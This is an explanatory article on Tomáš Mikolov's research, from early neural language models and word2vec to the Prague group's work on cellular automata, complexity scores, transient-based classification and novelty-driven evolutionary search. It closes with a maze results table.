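# Tomáš Mikolov's research on complex systems and open-ended evolution as a route to AI

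## Before 2020: from language models to cellular automata

Tomáš Mikolov is a Czech computer scientist whose early work helped make neural networks a standard tool for processing language. He is best known for word2vec, a program that learns to represent words as lists of numbers. Since 2019 he and colleagues in Prague have studied how complexity can grow by itself in complex systems. A complex system has many simple parts that follow local rules, and its overall behaviour is hard to predict from those rules. Mikolov believes that AI that evolves and grows more complex by itself is a more promising route to general intelligence than ever larger statistical models. Much of the group's work uses cellular automata, grids of cells that all change state at the same time, following the same simple rule.

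### Language models

Mikolov began building language models, programs that predict the next word of a text, for his master's thesis at Brno University of Technology in 2006. One of the first was a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a memory of earlier words. In an interview that TU Delft hosts online, he recalled that it did worse at first than a simpler network. Training on large datasets often failed because some corrections to the network's weights became enormous and destroyed what it had learned. He fixed this by capping corrections at a threshold. This crude fix let recurrent networks learn from much more text, and his best results roughly halved the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of older models that counted short runs of words. He published his code in 2010 and finished his doctorate in 2012.

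At Google he turned to word representations. Colleagues there were training whole language models and then keeping only the word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words. Mikolov trained a much smaller network to produce only the vectors, so an ordinary desktop computer could process hundreds of millions of words in a few hours. The vectors had a surprising regularity that he had first noticed as an intern at Microsoft Research. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result whose nearest vector is "queen". A conference rejected the first word2vec paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), but interest rose sharply once Google released the code that summer.

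Mikolov moved to Facebook's AI laboratory in 2014. He was already thinking about complex systems by then, if his own account is right. He told the same interviewer that he had hoped recurrent networks would be a shortcut to such systems, with new structures emerging inside the network's memory. The usual designs had too little memory for that.

### The 2015 roadmap

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, at Facebook, set out a plan for a machine that learns new concepts through communication about as fast as a person with similar prior knowledge. They proposed training this machine, called the Learner, in a simulated world with a Teacher and an Environment. The Teacher, a simple script, sets tasks in something close to natural language and gives rewards of 1 or −1. The Environment, also a script, is a small world of cells, walls and objects that responds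 only to exact commands such as "I move". The Learner receives all of this as a stream of bits.

The lessons build on one another:

1. The Teacher rewards the Learner for repeating characters, then words, then valid commands to the Environment.
2. The reward comes only if the command has its intended effect, so a correct order to move earns nothing when a wall is in the way.
3. The Teacher names sequences of actions. After a successful "move and move" it adds that this is called "move two times", and later gives only the short order.
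4. Orders come to require small programs. To "find an apple", the Learner has to move and look, again and again, until an apple appears.
5. The Learner finds out that asking the Teacher for directions brings the reward sooner than searching at random.

Between tasks there is free time to explore. Human users eventually take over from the Teacher, and explicit reward might stop altogether.

This differed clearly from ordinary machine learning, in which a system trains on a fixed set of examples and is then tested on similar ones. Mikolov and his co-authors objected that such a test can favour memorisation, because a look-up table with enough examples would seem to have learned any regularity. They wanted to count how many new tasks a Learner masters in a fixed time, so that failed attempts would use up some of that time. They also imagined a public competition whose final tasks would differ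 considerably from the practice ones. For instance, the Teacher might speak a new language.

The departure was only partial, however. People still write the tasks and decide what earns a reward, and the Learner still maximises its average reward over time. Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged that the scheme could count as reinforcement learning, the established method of training by reward. They also had no concrete design for the Learner. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), a survey of routes to human-level AI, likewise found that some critical elements lacked concrete suggestions. The 2017 follow-up by Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, *CommAI*, supplied a platform for testing such machines.

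The roadmap did conjecture that the Learner should be a computer able to represent any algorithm. It should also compute in parallel, using simple units that can grow in number as tasks demand. The three cited the mathematician John von Neumann's cellular automaton as an example. They gave it little attention at the time, but in the lecture slides *A Roadmap Towards Machine Intelligence*, Novotný (2021) lists two of Mikolov's 2020 papers on complex systems as possible answers to the question the roadmap left open.

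### The 2019 seminar

In February 2019, while still at Facebook, Mikolov started a seminar at Charles University in Prague with the help of Jiří Tůma. In the opening slides, *Evolving Structures in Mathematics* (Mikolov, 2019), he asked whether life, intelligence, culture and language might all arise from a simple system, so that their complexity is only apparent. He then discussed Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a "child machine" and educate it. Turing himself compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

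The claim that evolution makes things more complex requires a definition of complexity. In the second lecture, Mikolov (2019) started with minimum description length, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. An irregular string needs a longer program than "abababab…" of the same length. By this measure, random noise is the most complex, which is counterintuitive. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann therefore divided the description into regularities and incompressible noise, and counted only the regularities. His measure is closer to intuition but still relies on minimum description length, which no algorithm can compute. The group's complexity score, first published later that year, is a practical substitute.

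By March the participants were discussing four questions from Mikolov, listed in Charles University's *Informace k semináři Evolving structures in mathematics NMMB471* (2019). Can one define the set of mathematical models in which open-ended evolution can occur? What would one concrete model look like? How could people steer its evolution so that the results are understandable or useful? How does evolution relate to description length? Two of the speakers that spring, Barbora Hudcová and Hugo Cisneros, later became his co-authors. According to the syllabus of a related course, Charles University's *Evolving Structures in Mathematics*, AI research should take its inspiration from evolution instead of the brain.

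### The group at CIIRC

Mikolov joined CIIRC, the Czech Technical University's institute of informatics, robotics and cybernetics, in April 2020. The institute's announcement, *Internationally acclaimed expert Tomáš Mikolov coming from Facebook AI to join CIIRC*, said he would return to basic research, work on complex systems among other things, and build a team that would try to develop strong AI gradually, as natural evolution had produced complex life. In the accompanying interview, he complained about the image classifiers and game programs of the time, saying that neural networks had to start again from the beginning when a task changed slightly and that a game-playing program failed if a single rule changed. He also said that nobody had good ideas for making complex systems work and that the research might be "something of a lottery".

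His group took the name Foundational AI. Its stated goal, in CIIRC CTU's *Foundational AI*, is AI that learns complex tasks with no more supervision than a typical human needs. Its research topics are unsupervised learning as the evolution of complex systems, diversity in evolutionary learning algorithms, and measures of complexity growth. Possible applications include chatbots that learn while talking to users. RICAIP, the research centre that made his appointment possible, lists him as on leave of absence in an undated profile, *Tomáš Mikolov*.

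### Cellular automata

Von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam proposed cellular automata in the 1940s. Von Neumann wanted a machine that could build a copy of itself. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At every step, all the cells update at once, and the same rule determines each cell's next state from its neighbourhood.

In an elementary cellular automaton, the simplest kind, the grid is one row, each cell is 0 or 1, and the neighbourhood is the cell itself plus the cell on either side. If cᵢ(t) is the state of cell i at step t, and Φ is the rule, then

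cᵢ(t+1) = Φ(cᵢ₋₁(t), cᵢ(t), cᵢ₊₁(t)).

Three two-state cells can form 2³ = 8 patterns. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A rule's number is its eight outputs, listed in order from pattern 111 to pattern 000 and read as a binary number. Rule 110, which MathWorld's *Rule 110* illustrates, has the outputs 01101110, and 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 110.

| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
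|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a row of 0s with a single 1, the cell just left of the 1 has the neighbourhood 001, so it becomes 1. The 1 itself has 010 and stays 1. The cell to its right has 100 and stays 0. The next row is therefore 11, and the row after that is 111. The middle cell now has the neighbourhood 111 and becomes 0, which gives 1101. That 0 has the neighbourhood 101, so it becomes 1 again in the next step.

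```
step 0        1
step 1       11
step 2      111
step 3     1101
step 4    11111
step 5   110001
```

The pattern grows only to the left, because 001 produces a 1 and 100 does not. Over hundreds of steps it develops small structures that travel and collide. Cook proved in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004) that rule 110 can perform universal computation, meaning that it can carry out any algorithm given a suitable starting row. That row is infinite, with a repeating pattern on either side. It is not known whether a finite pattern such as the single 1 would work (Esolang, *Rule 110*).

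Other rules behave quite differently. Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, sorted one-dimensional automata into four classes:

- Class 1: almost every starting row ends in the same uniform state.
- Class 2: the row settles into a fixed pattern or a short repeating cycle.
- Class 3: the pattern stays disordered and looks random, as with rules 18 and 45.
- Class 4: localised structures form, last a long time and interact, as with rule 110.

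Stephen Wolfram first made this division by looking at thousands of pictures, and later found that many measurable properties correlated with it. It is still not rigorous. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (Cisneros, 2023), a doctoral thesis that Mikolov co-supervised, notes that researchers disagree about which of the 256 elementary rules belong in class 3 and which in class 4. The difference between the two classes matters for the Prague work because disordered systems cannot preserve information about their past, so they have nothing to build on.

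The best-known automaton with lasting structures is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on a two-dimensional grid where each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The rule doesn't include movement, but the grid supports gliders, small patterns that keep their form as they move one cell diagonally every four steps. This is emergence, the appearance of large-scale structures that the rules don't specify. Enthusiasts have built logic gates from streams of colliding gliders and used such parts to build a universal computer, though a slight disturbance destroys it. Mikolov likes the example because novel patterns appear even though the Game of Life involves no chance.

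### Open-ended evolution

Mikolov is looking for open-ended evolution, which requires more than novel patterns. It is a process that keeps producing new and more complex forms, as life on Earth seems to have done. There is no agreed formal definition. Cisneros reviews three competing lists of requirements and observes that researchers keep having to revise them in light of later evidence.

Strictly speaking, no deterministic cellular automaton on a finite grid can be open-ended. It has a finite number of configurations, so one must eventually recur, and the system then repeats itself. The repetition can start very late, because even a row of 100 two-state cells has 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, or about 10³⁰. The practical question is how much happens before then.

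Earlier researchers mostly began at a higher level, with organisms. In Tierra, a simulated world from 1991, self-copying programs evolved into parasites that exploited other programs' computing power. Avida also evolves populations of self-copying programs. L. B. Soros and Kenneth Stanley built Chromaria around four conditions they thought necessary for open-endedness. First, individuals must pass some non-trivial test before they reproduce. Second, new individuals must create new ways of passing it. Third, individuals must themselves determine how and where they interact with the world. Fourth, their size and complexity must have no limit in principle.

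Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2019), in *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, credit most of these worlds with some success at reproducing key aspects of evolving life. But they object that each works only in a tightly constrained environment, usually with organisms assembled from ready-made building blocks. Tierra's designer, for example, supplied the ability to self-copy, so the simulation cannot show how it might arise. The three researchers prefer cellular automata because these "rely on a very few assumptions" and can still produce a very wide range of behaviour. An automaton has no built-in organisms or reproduction, so any evolution that appeared in one would owe much less to the designer.

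Cisneros concedes that going from elementary rules to anything like high-level evolution appears harder than starting from units that can already evolve. Von Neumann's self-copying pattern, and a simpler one that Christopher Langton designed later, both needed a lot of human design, break easily and cannot grow in complexity. Some researchers think open-ended evolution requires something like conservation of matter, which the Game of Life lacks, since its live cells multiply without using anything up.

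The right rule is also hard to find. There are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, two-state automata on a square grid with the Game of Life's neighbourhood. Of the 512 outputs in Conway's rule, 140 are 1s, and the probability that a rule drawn uniformly at random has the same proportion is about 8 × 10⁻²⁶. Nobody can look through pictures of all these automata, as Wolfram could with the elementary rules, so the group first needed a way for a computer to recognise an automaton worth looking at.

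## 2019 and 2020: measuring and seeing the growth of complexity

The group began with an ordinary file compressor. Compressors shorten repetitive data, so the length of the output roughly indicates how regular a pattern is. For their 2019 paper, Cisneros and colleagues ran all 256 elementary automata for 512 steps from a single 1 and compressed the final row with DEFLATE, the algorithm behind gzip and PNG files. DEFLATE replaces a repeated stretch with a pointer to its earlier occurrence and gives common symbols shorter codes.

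The compressed lengths fell into clusters that matched Wolfram's four classes. Uniform and repetitive rules had the shortest outputs, and class 4 rules were in the middle. The six longest outputs all came from disordered class 3 rules, so noise scores highest on this measure. *Frequency-Histogram Coarse Graining in Elementary Cellular Automata and 2D CA* (2025) repeats this objection to compression. The middle of the range is also hard to interpret, because a rule whose disorder spreads slowly can have the same compressed length as one with gliders.

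A perfect compressor would not solve the problem. Every state of an automaton has a short exact description: the rule, the grid size, the starting state and the number of steps. That description is about equally long for all elementary rules, whether they produce stripes or apparent chaos.

### Comparing two moments

A system that builds on its past should carry some of its patterns forward. The researchers therefore took two states of the same automaton, some steps apart, and compressed them first separately and then joined end to end. If C stands for compressed length, the joint compression score is

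[C(earlier) + C(later)] / C(earlier followed by later).

Two states with nothing in common take up as much space together as they do separately, so their score is about 1. If the later state repeats the earlier one, pointers can replace nearly all of the later state, and the score approaches 2. A surviving glider raises the score a little, and a larger surviving structure raises it more.

Noise no longer scored highest, but the top scores went to rules that leave the row unchanged or only shift it sideways. The researchers had to add a condition that the compressed length grow by some minimum amount between the start and the end of the run. With this condition, the top-scoring elementary rules were complex but still structured.

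The method works poorly on two-dimensional grids. DEFLATE reads a single line of symbols, so the rows have to be joined end to end, which separates vertically adjacent cells. It also cannot recognise a pattern that has been rotated or flipped, and it looks back only a limited distance.

### Predicting a cell from its neighbours

Some compressors first predict each symbol and then spend few bits on the ones they predicted well. The researchers kept the prediction and dropped the encoding. Their simplest predictor is a lookup table. For every arrangement of neighbours in the grid, it records how often the middle cell is in each state, and these frequencies serve as probabilities. The table's error, known as cross-entropy, is

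L = −(1/N) Σ log p(state of cell i, given its neighbours),

where N is the number of cells. On a checkerboard the neighbours determine the middle cell completely, and L is 0. On a random grid with three equally common states the neighbours are no help, so each state has probability 1/3 and L is log 3, or about 1.10.

The table soon has too few examples. Three-state cells with 24 neighbours allow 3²⁴ arrangements, about 280 billion, while a grid of 256 × 256 cells supplies 65,536 examples. The table also treats two arrangements as unrelated even if they differ only in one unimportant cell. A small neural network avoids both problems because it can generalise from similar arrangements. The paper's network has one hidden layer of ten units. It takes the neighbours' states and returns a probability for each possible state of the middle cell.

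Mikolov's language models do much the same with words, and their perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy. A text compressor can use only the preceding symbols, since the decompressor must rebuild the text in order. Nobody needs to rebuild the grid from the complexity measure, so the network can use cells on all sides. One version of word2vec similarly predicts a word from the words before and after it.

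### The complexity score

The researchers train the network on the grid at step T and then test it, without further training, on the grid τ steps later. The complexity score is

L(T) / L(T+τ).

The table below works through some typical cases. The errors are invented for illustration, except for the value of 1.10 for three-state noise.

| What the grid does | L(T) | L(T+τ) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
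| Stays frozen in some pattern | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Stays random | 1.10 | 1.10 | about 1 |
| Keeps the same gliders, which move around | 0.20 | 0.20 | about 1 |
| Fills up with spreading disorder | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Settles down from disorder into structures | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |

A frozen grid scores exactly 1 because both errors are measured on identical grids. If the grid is completely uniform, both errors are close to 0 and the ratio means little. Steady noise also scores about 1, since a network that gives every state a probability of 1/3 predicts later grids as well as the first. In practice the score should be slightly lower, because the network will have memorised a few chance patterns in the first grid that do not recur. Gliders score about 1 because the network's predictions depend only on a cell's neighbourhood, not its position on the grid.

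The ratio alone therefore can't distinguish lasting structures from a frozen grid, and it barely distinguishes them from steady noise. It needs a further condition, such as that the grid is still changing and L(T) is neither very low nor close to its maximum. Cisneros and his co-authors stated no such general condition for the network's score, although they left out static runs when they ranked the Game of Life.

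A deeper problem is that the score, which the paper presents as a measure of growing complexity, mainly measures whether non-trivial patterns persist. If new kinds of structure appear after step T, the network predicts them badly and the score falls. Persistence is probably necessary for evolution, but a system that kept producing new forms could score lower as a result, especially over long delays.

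### Comparison with human judgement

To test whether the score was useful in practice, the researchers generated 500 three-state rules on a two-dimensional grid. Choosing every output of a rule at random gives complete disorder more than 99% of the time, so they first drew the proportion of outputs for each state, say 10%, 50% and 40%, and then filled in the rule to match. According to Cisneros, five people labelled the rules by majority vote. They found 46 interesting, meaning they could see non-trivial structures, and 454 uninteresting.

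The main measure was average precision. It is calculated by finding, at each interesting rule in the ranking, the share of rules up to that point that are interesting, and then averaging these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 46/500, or 0.092. The network scored between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the delay and on how many neighbours it used. The lookup table scored 0.07 to 0.10, no better than chance.

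In one of the network's best configurations, with a radius of three cells and a delay of five steps, the ten highest-scoring rules were all interesting. The top 100 contained 41 of the 46 interesting rules, compared with about nine expected in a random 100. The other 59 were uninteresting, so the score can narrow a search, but a person still has to pick out the interesting rules.

The researchers also used the measures to classify rules as interesting or not, training on 70% of the rules and testing on the other 30%. Always answering "no" gave an accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.913 for compressed length, 0.926 for the lookup table and 0.953 for the network. These differences are small in absolute terms because the test set had only 150 rules. The network classified about 143 of them correctly, and always answering "no" classified 135 correctly.

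These results probably overstate somewhat how well the score works. The researchers chose this ratio over other combinations of the two errors because it did best on their own data. The labels are also subjective, and people who look for visible structures may miss complex processes that look unremarkable.

The score helped find unusual automata in larger random samples. From the 20 highest-scoring of 1,700 two-state rules, the researchers picked out three that spontaneously produced gliders from a small disordered square. A search of 2,500 three-state rules found small cell-like structures that interact and copy themselves and other patterns. The Game of Life ranked in the top 1% of the randomly generated rules, counting only runs that did not end in a static grid.

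None of this is evolution, which needs forms that vary and pass on their variations, whereas a glider keeps its form. Cisneros and colleagues described spontaneous gliders as a first step towards finding larger structures, and suggested an environment that gives more computing resources to the parts of a system with the highest scores. This fits awkwardly with their wish, in the same conclusion, to avoid any objective function (a fixed quantity for the system to maximise), because a score that brought more resources would become such an objective. Patterns that merely persist could then do well.

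### Coarse-graining

Some of the interesting patterns appeared less often on small grids, which suggested that larger grids might support more complex structures. But nobody can follow millions of cells by eye, and measures designed for small grids may miss large patterns. Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov took up this problem in *Visualizing computation in large-scale cellular automata*, a 2020 conference paper that they posted online in 2021. They used coarse-graining, which replaces each block of cells with a single cell so that large patterns become visible. This removes detail only from the picture, and the original automaton runs unchanged.

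They compared three ways to choose the state of the new cell:

- The histogram method counts how often each kind of block occurs. There are 16 possible 2 × 2 blocks of two-state cells. Common blocks become 0 and rare ones become 1, so the background disappears and unusual events stand out.
- Clustering, with the K-means algorithm, groups blocks that differ in few cells and gives each group a state.
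- An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes a block into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The largest of these numbers can determine the new state.

Elementary rule 18, one of the class 3 rules, shows why such filtering is useful. A cell becomes 1 only if it is 0 and exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. The row tends to form stretches where every other cell is 0. These zeros fall on even positions in some stretches and odd positions in others, and the boundaries between the two kinds wander through the apparent noise. The histogram method revealed both the stretches and the boundaries without prior information about the rule. The result closely resembled earlier work by James Hanson and James Crutchfield, whose method requires a detailed analysis of each rule. The simpler histogram method needs a lot of data, however. The researchers used rows of 3,000 cells and 6,000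 steps, and in rule 54 some particles that were close together merged.

For a larger test, they sampled 3,600 two-dimensional rules with three or four states and kept the 100 with the highest complexity scores. They ran these on grids of 4,096 × 4,096 cells, shrank the grids eightfold in each direction, and recomputed the scores. The figures are the share of rules that still scored above the original threshold.

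| Method | Still interesting |
|---|---|
| Averaging | 19.3% |
| Clustering | 40.4% |
| Histogram | 82.4% |
| Autoencoder | 84.2% |

Averaging does badly because background cells outnumber the cells of thin structures within a block. In one automaton, lines four cells wide vanished when the blocks were eight cells wide. Averaging is also a weak baseline for cells with more than two states, because the state numbers are only labels. The average of states 0 and 2 is state 1, which may not occur in the block. The histogram method did almost as well as the autoencoder and is faster and much easier to apply, since it requires no training.

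But "interesting" here means a high score on the 2019 measure. Nobody labelled the reduced grids, so any flaw in that measure also affects the 82% and 84% figures. If it scores persistent patterns as growing in complexity, a coarse-graining method can pass the test by preserving those patterns.

The pictures are perhaps better evidence. One automaton from the sample produces a small glider that cycles through three positions. On a larger grid the gliders form trails, and on a still larger one Cisneros and colleagues found triangular waves made of thousands of gliders, which travel and collide. The behaviour differs from one scale to the next, as it does in nature, where one can learn little about individual molecules from the movement of a cloud. But these waves are far from anything that inherits traits and varies.

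### Foundation models as judges

Later researchers tried to replace hand-made measures with foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad collections of data. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, ASAL, in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*. They argued that low-level measures almost always miss what people mean by complexity, and that a model trained on natural images represents pictures in a more human way. They used CLIP to evaluate pictures. It was trained on captioned images from the internet to turn pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers.

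ASAL can search for simulations that match a text, for a varied set of simulations, or for open-ended simulations. To measure open-endedness, it compares each picture in a run with all the earlier ones and records the similarity to the closest match. A simulation with a lower average similarity counts as more open-ended. A frozen grid gets the worst possible score. Steady noise should also score badly, because noisy pictures look much alike even when most cells have changed.

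ASAL's score is high when a later state looks new, which makes it nearly the opposite of the 2019 score, which is high when a later state resembles an earlier one. ASAL's score is closer to the idea of open-ended evolution, though it does not require the new forms to build on the old.

Kumar and his co-authors used CLIP to rank all 262,144 "Life-like" automata, two-state rules in which a cell's next state depends only on its present state and its number of live neighbours. The Game of Life came in the top 5%. The Prague score placed it in the top 1%, but the two rankings cover different sets of rules, so the difference does not show that CLIP is a worse judge. In a separate search for varied simulations, CLIP gave better results than raw pixels, but the researchers judged this by eye and did not include a predictor like the one from 2019. Gangloff (2026) points out in *What makes a theorem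 interesting?* that people often leave such judgements to a hand-picked measure or a language model without knowing whether either matches human values. The Prague group's 500 labelled rules at least provided a direct check of this for its own score.

Patterns that look new also don't necessarily behave like life. Yin (2026), in *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, tested the same 262,144 rules for patterns that multiply and found them in 20,152 (7.69%). Stricter tests, in which a pattern had to copy itself on an empty grid and usually failed to do so after losing one cell, reduced the estimate to 1.56%. The correlation between multiplying patterns and ASAL's open-endedness score was −0.002.

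That result calls for some caution, because when Yin repeated the basic test with runs twice as long, 66% of a sample of supposedly negative rules came out positive, and such unreliable labels can hide a real correlation. The number of live cells was steadier under rules with multiplying patterns, changing by an average of 21% of the grid per step, compared with about 34% under other rules. This finding may be more informative, and it gives some support to the idea that evolution needs something like conservation of matter.

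Other researchers have also used models to choose the direction of the search. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) used Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. A model called Gemma-3 was given a video of each simulation and proposed the next target, and ASAL then searched for a simulation to match it. The average open-endedness score, typically about 0.05, rose by only 0.009 over eight rounds when the search pursued just the newest target. When the search had to satisfy all the targets so far, the score rose by 0.002, which was within the margin of error. Gemma-3 also repeatedly proposed biological targets, such as "pulsating bioluminescence" when the starting point was "a pepperoni pizza".

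Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring, allows a direct comparison with human choices. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt it with models in place of the users (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). The models often published dozens of near-copies of one picture and kept returning to the same pictures. The human collection did better on most measures, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the models 1,000 different personalities raised one measure of variety slightly above the human level, but that measure relied on captions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also bred the pictures. Between 10% and 20% of the pictures in those collections were meaningless, noisy patterns, which scored very highly for variety, much as noise had with the file compressor.

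## 2020 to 2022: classifying automata, rewarding novelty and testing learners

The complexity score depends on choices such as the delay between the two grids, and compression has a similar weakness. Hector Zenil had grouped the elementary rules by the compressed size of their whole histories, which roughly separated Wolfram's classes 1 and 2 from classes 3 and 4. Hudcová and Mikolov (2020), in *Classification of Complex Systems Based on Transients*, repeated this with longer runs, and rule 110 was no longer in the complex group. Starting from a random row gave entirely different groups.

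Their own method measures how many steps an automaton on a finite grid runs before it starts to repeat itself, regardless of what its patterns look like. These steps are called its transient.

### Classification by transients

The length of a transient depends on the starting row and the grid size, so Hudcová and Mikolov averaged it over random starting rows and measured how the average grew with grid size. They joined the ends of each row to form a ring, typically of 20 to 200 cells. At each size they sampled rows until the average was probably within 10% of its true value. They then fitted constant, logarithmic, linear, polynomial and exponential curves to the averages and classified the rule by the best fit.

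Rule 128 is a simple example of logarithmic growth in transient length. A cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are 1, so every run of 1s loses a cell at each end per step. The longest run in a random row of n cells has about log₂ n cells, and the row is empty after roughly half that many steps. A row of 10,000 cells therefore takes only about twice as many steps to empty as a row of 100.

Linear growth suggests that distant cells affect each other. Information in an elementary automaton moves at most one cell per step, so combining information from opposite sides of the ring takes about n/2 steps. Exponential growth is possible because a row of n cells has 2ⁿ configurations, and a disordered rule can pass through very many of them before repeating one.

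Hudcová and Mikolov think of the transient as a computation and the cycle as its stored result. On this view, rules with bounded transients can compute only trivial things, and rules with exponential transients are inefficient. They used the average transient rather than the longest because they wanted rules that behave in complex ways from ordinary starting rows, not just from special ones, which become harder to find as the grid grows.

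Swapping left and right, or 0 and 1, does not change a rule's behaviour in any important way, which reduces the 256 elementary rules to 88 distinct ones.

| Growth of the average transient | Distinct rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 27 | 0, 204 |
| Logarithmic | 39 | 128 |
| Linear | 8 | 62, 110, 184 |
| Exponential | 6 | 30, 45, 54 |
| Irregular, but predictable by algebra | 4 | 90 |
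| Fast, with order or disorder depending on the start | 4 | 18 |

The boundary between logarithmic and linear growth is slightly uncertain even in the paper, which lists nine rules as linear and 38 as logarithmic.

The result agrees well with Wolfram's classes for the simplest rules, since those with bounded or logarithmic transients belong to class 1 or 2. It agrees less well on class 4, which matters most for the group's purpose. The paper lists three rules as definite or possible members of that class, and only rule 110 is linear. The other two, rules 54 and 73, are exponential, like the chaotic rules. Hudcová and Mikolov suggest that rule 54 may compute inefficiently on average. Most of the linear rules belong to class 2. Among the linear rules, only 110 and 62 have transients that grow by more than one step per added cell, and these two also produce the most interesting pictures.

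The Game of Life also fits a straight line closely. To see whether the method could find new automata, Hudcová and Mikolov drew 10,000 random two-dimensional rules with three states and the same eight neighbours as the Game of Life. Of these, 72.62% were exponential, 18.21% logarithmic, 1.17% linear and 1.03% polynomial, with roughly quadratic growth. None was bounded, and 6.97% fitted no curve well enough or took too long to run.

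Hudcová and Mikolov saw local structures in the linear automata they looked at. The structures interacted in complex ways if the transient grew steeply and soon died out if it grew slowly. The exponential automata had no visible structures. Keeping only the linear and polynomial automata would leave about 220 of the 10,000 for a person to inspect. But Hudcová and Mikolov did not count how many of those were interesting, so it is unclear whether the method finds more good automata than the complexity score does.

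They also warned that the "linear" class might disappear with more data. Slow exponential growth or fast logarithmic growth can look like a straight line over a limited range of sizes, so the class may simply contain the rules whose growth could not be identified from the data. Even truly linear transients are short by the standards of open-ended evolution, because an automaton on a row ten times as long takes only about ten times as long to start repeating itself.

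### The 2021 follow-ups

Hudcová and Mikolov (2021), in *Classification of Discrete Dynamical Systems Based on Transients*, extended the method to random Boolean networks. Each node in such a network is 0 or 1 and updates by a random rule that takes the states of randomly chosen nodes as inputs. Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau had already derived where these networks change from order to chaos. If p is the probability that a node's rule outputs 1, the critical average number of inputs is

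K = 1 / [2p(1 − p)],

which is 2 when p is 1/2. The sampled networks had logarithmic transients below the critical value, linear ones at it and exponential ones above it. This is the best evidence for the method, because it matches a boundary that other researchers had found by mathematical analysis.

The pair also tested Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Of seven small machines that can carry out any algorithm, six had transients that grew polynomially and one had transients that grew linearly. But the number of steps taken by a machine that only erases the tape cell by cell also grows linearly with the tape's length. Hudcová and Mikolov therefore concluded that linear or polynomial growth seems necessary for complexity but is not sufficient.

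They now interpreted such growth as a sign of a phase transition between order and chaos. This claim is hard to refute because systems at a phase transition typically take a long time to show their long-term behaviour. If a "linear" rule later proved logarithmic or exponential, the delay would still support the interpretation.

Hudcová and Mikolov (2021), in *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata*, compared what the rules can compute. They said that one rule emulates another if there is a way to write 0 and 1 as blocks of k cells so that k steps on the blocks give the same result as one step of the other rule on single cells. Rule 148, for example, emulates rule 184 with blocks of two cells. One encoding that works is 00 for 0 and 10 for 1. Rule 148 produces a 1 only from 111, 100 and 010, so the neighbourhood 011 develops like this:

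```
start     00 10 10    (stands for 0 1 1)
step 1      0101
step 2       10       (stands for 1)
```

The stretch shrinks because the cells at its ends lack a neighbour. Rule 184 also turns 011 into 1, and the encoding's results match Rule 184's for the other seven neighbourhoods. A rule can perform universal computation if it emulates another rule that can.

Rules 30 and 45 and their mirror images could not emulate any automaton with more than one state when their cells were grouped into blocks of 2 to 11. Hudcová and Mikolov proposed calling a rule "computationally chaotic" if this holds for blocks of every size, and conjectured that rules 30 and 45 qualify. This fits the earlier observation that disordered systems provide no structure to build on.

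The rest of the hierarchy is harder to reconcile with the transients. Rule 41 and its mirror image emulate the most rules, nine each, although their transients grow only logarithmically. Rule 54 emulates only seven, although its transients grow exponentially. Rule 110 can carry out any algorithm but is not among the rules that emulate the most others, so the count seems to measure how easily rules emulate one another with short blocks, not their full computing ability.

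### Sugar Search

A good classification might identify a promising system, but something still has to drive that system towards new forms. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Herel, Zogatova and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in evolutionary algorithms rather than cellular automata. These algorithms vary a population of candidate solutions and keep those that score best. Mikolov, a co-author, does not consider them real evolution, but they show how a scoring system can encourage or suppress variety.

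In a maze with a dead end beside the exit, for example, agents that score higher the closer they get to the exit crowd into the dead end and never take the longer way round. Novelty Search, an earlier method by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, instead scores an agent by the average distance between its behaviour and that of the k most similar agents, including some from earlier generations. In a maze, an agent's behaviour can simply mean the place where it stopped. For other tasks, someone has to decide how to measure the difference between two behaviours.

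Herel and his co-authors objected that in nature the environment rewards individuals for being different, without anyone measuring how different they are. In their alternative, Sugar Search, pieces of "sugar" lie at random places in the maze, and an agent scores one point for every piece it reaches first. An agent that follows others finds the sugar already taken. The algorithm doesn't define novelty, keep an archive of past behaviour or compare agents with each other. The limited supply of sugar forces agents to compete, much as conservation of matter would.

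The test used 250 agents, each with a small neural network that received the distance to the nearest obstacles and the direction of the exit. After each generation the best 10% survived unchanged, and the others received random changes to their networks. The table shows how many of 50 runs reached the exit and, in brackets, the average number of generations the successful runs needed.

| Search method | Medium maze | Hard maze | Super-hard maze |
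|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the exit | 50 (17.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty Search | 50 (10.4) | 23 (237.7) | 14 (345.3) |
| Sugar Search | 50 (11.7) | 35 (153.3) | 24 (280.4) |

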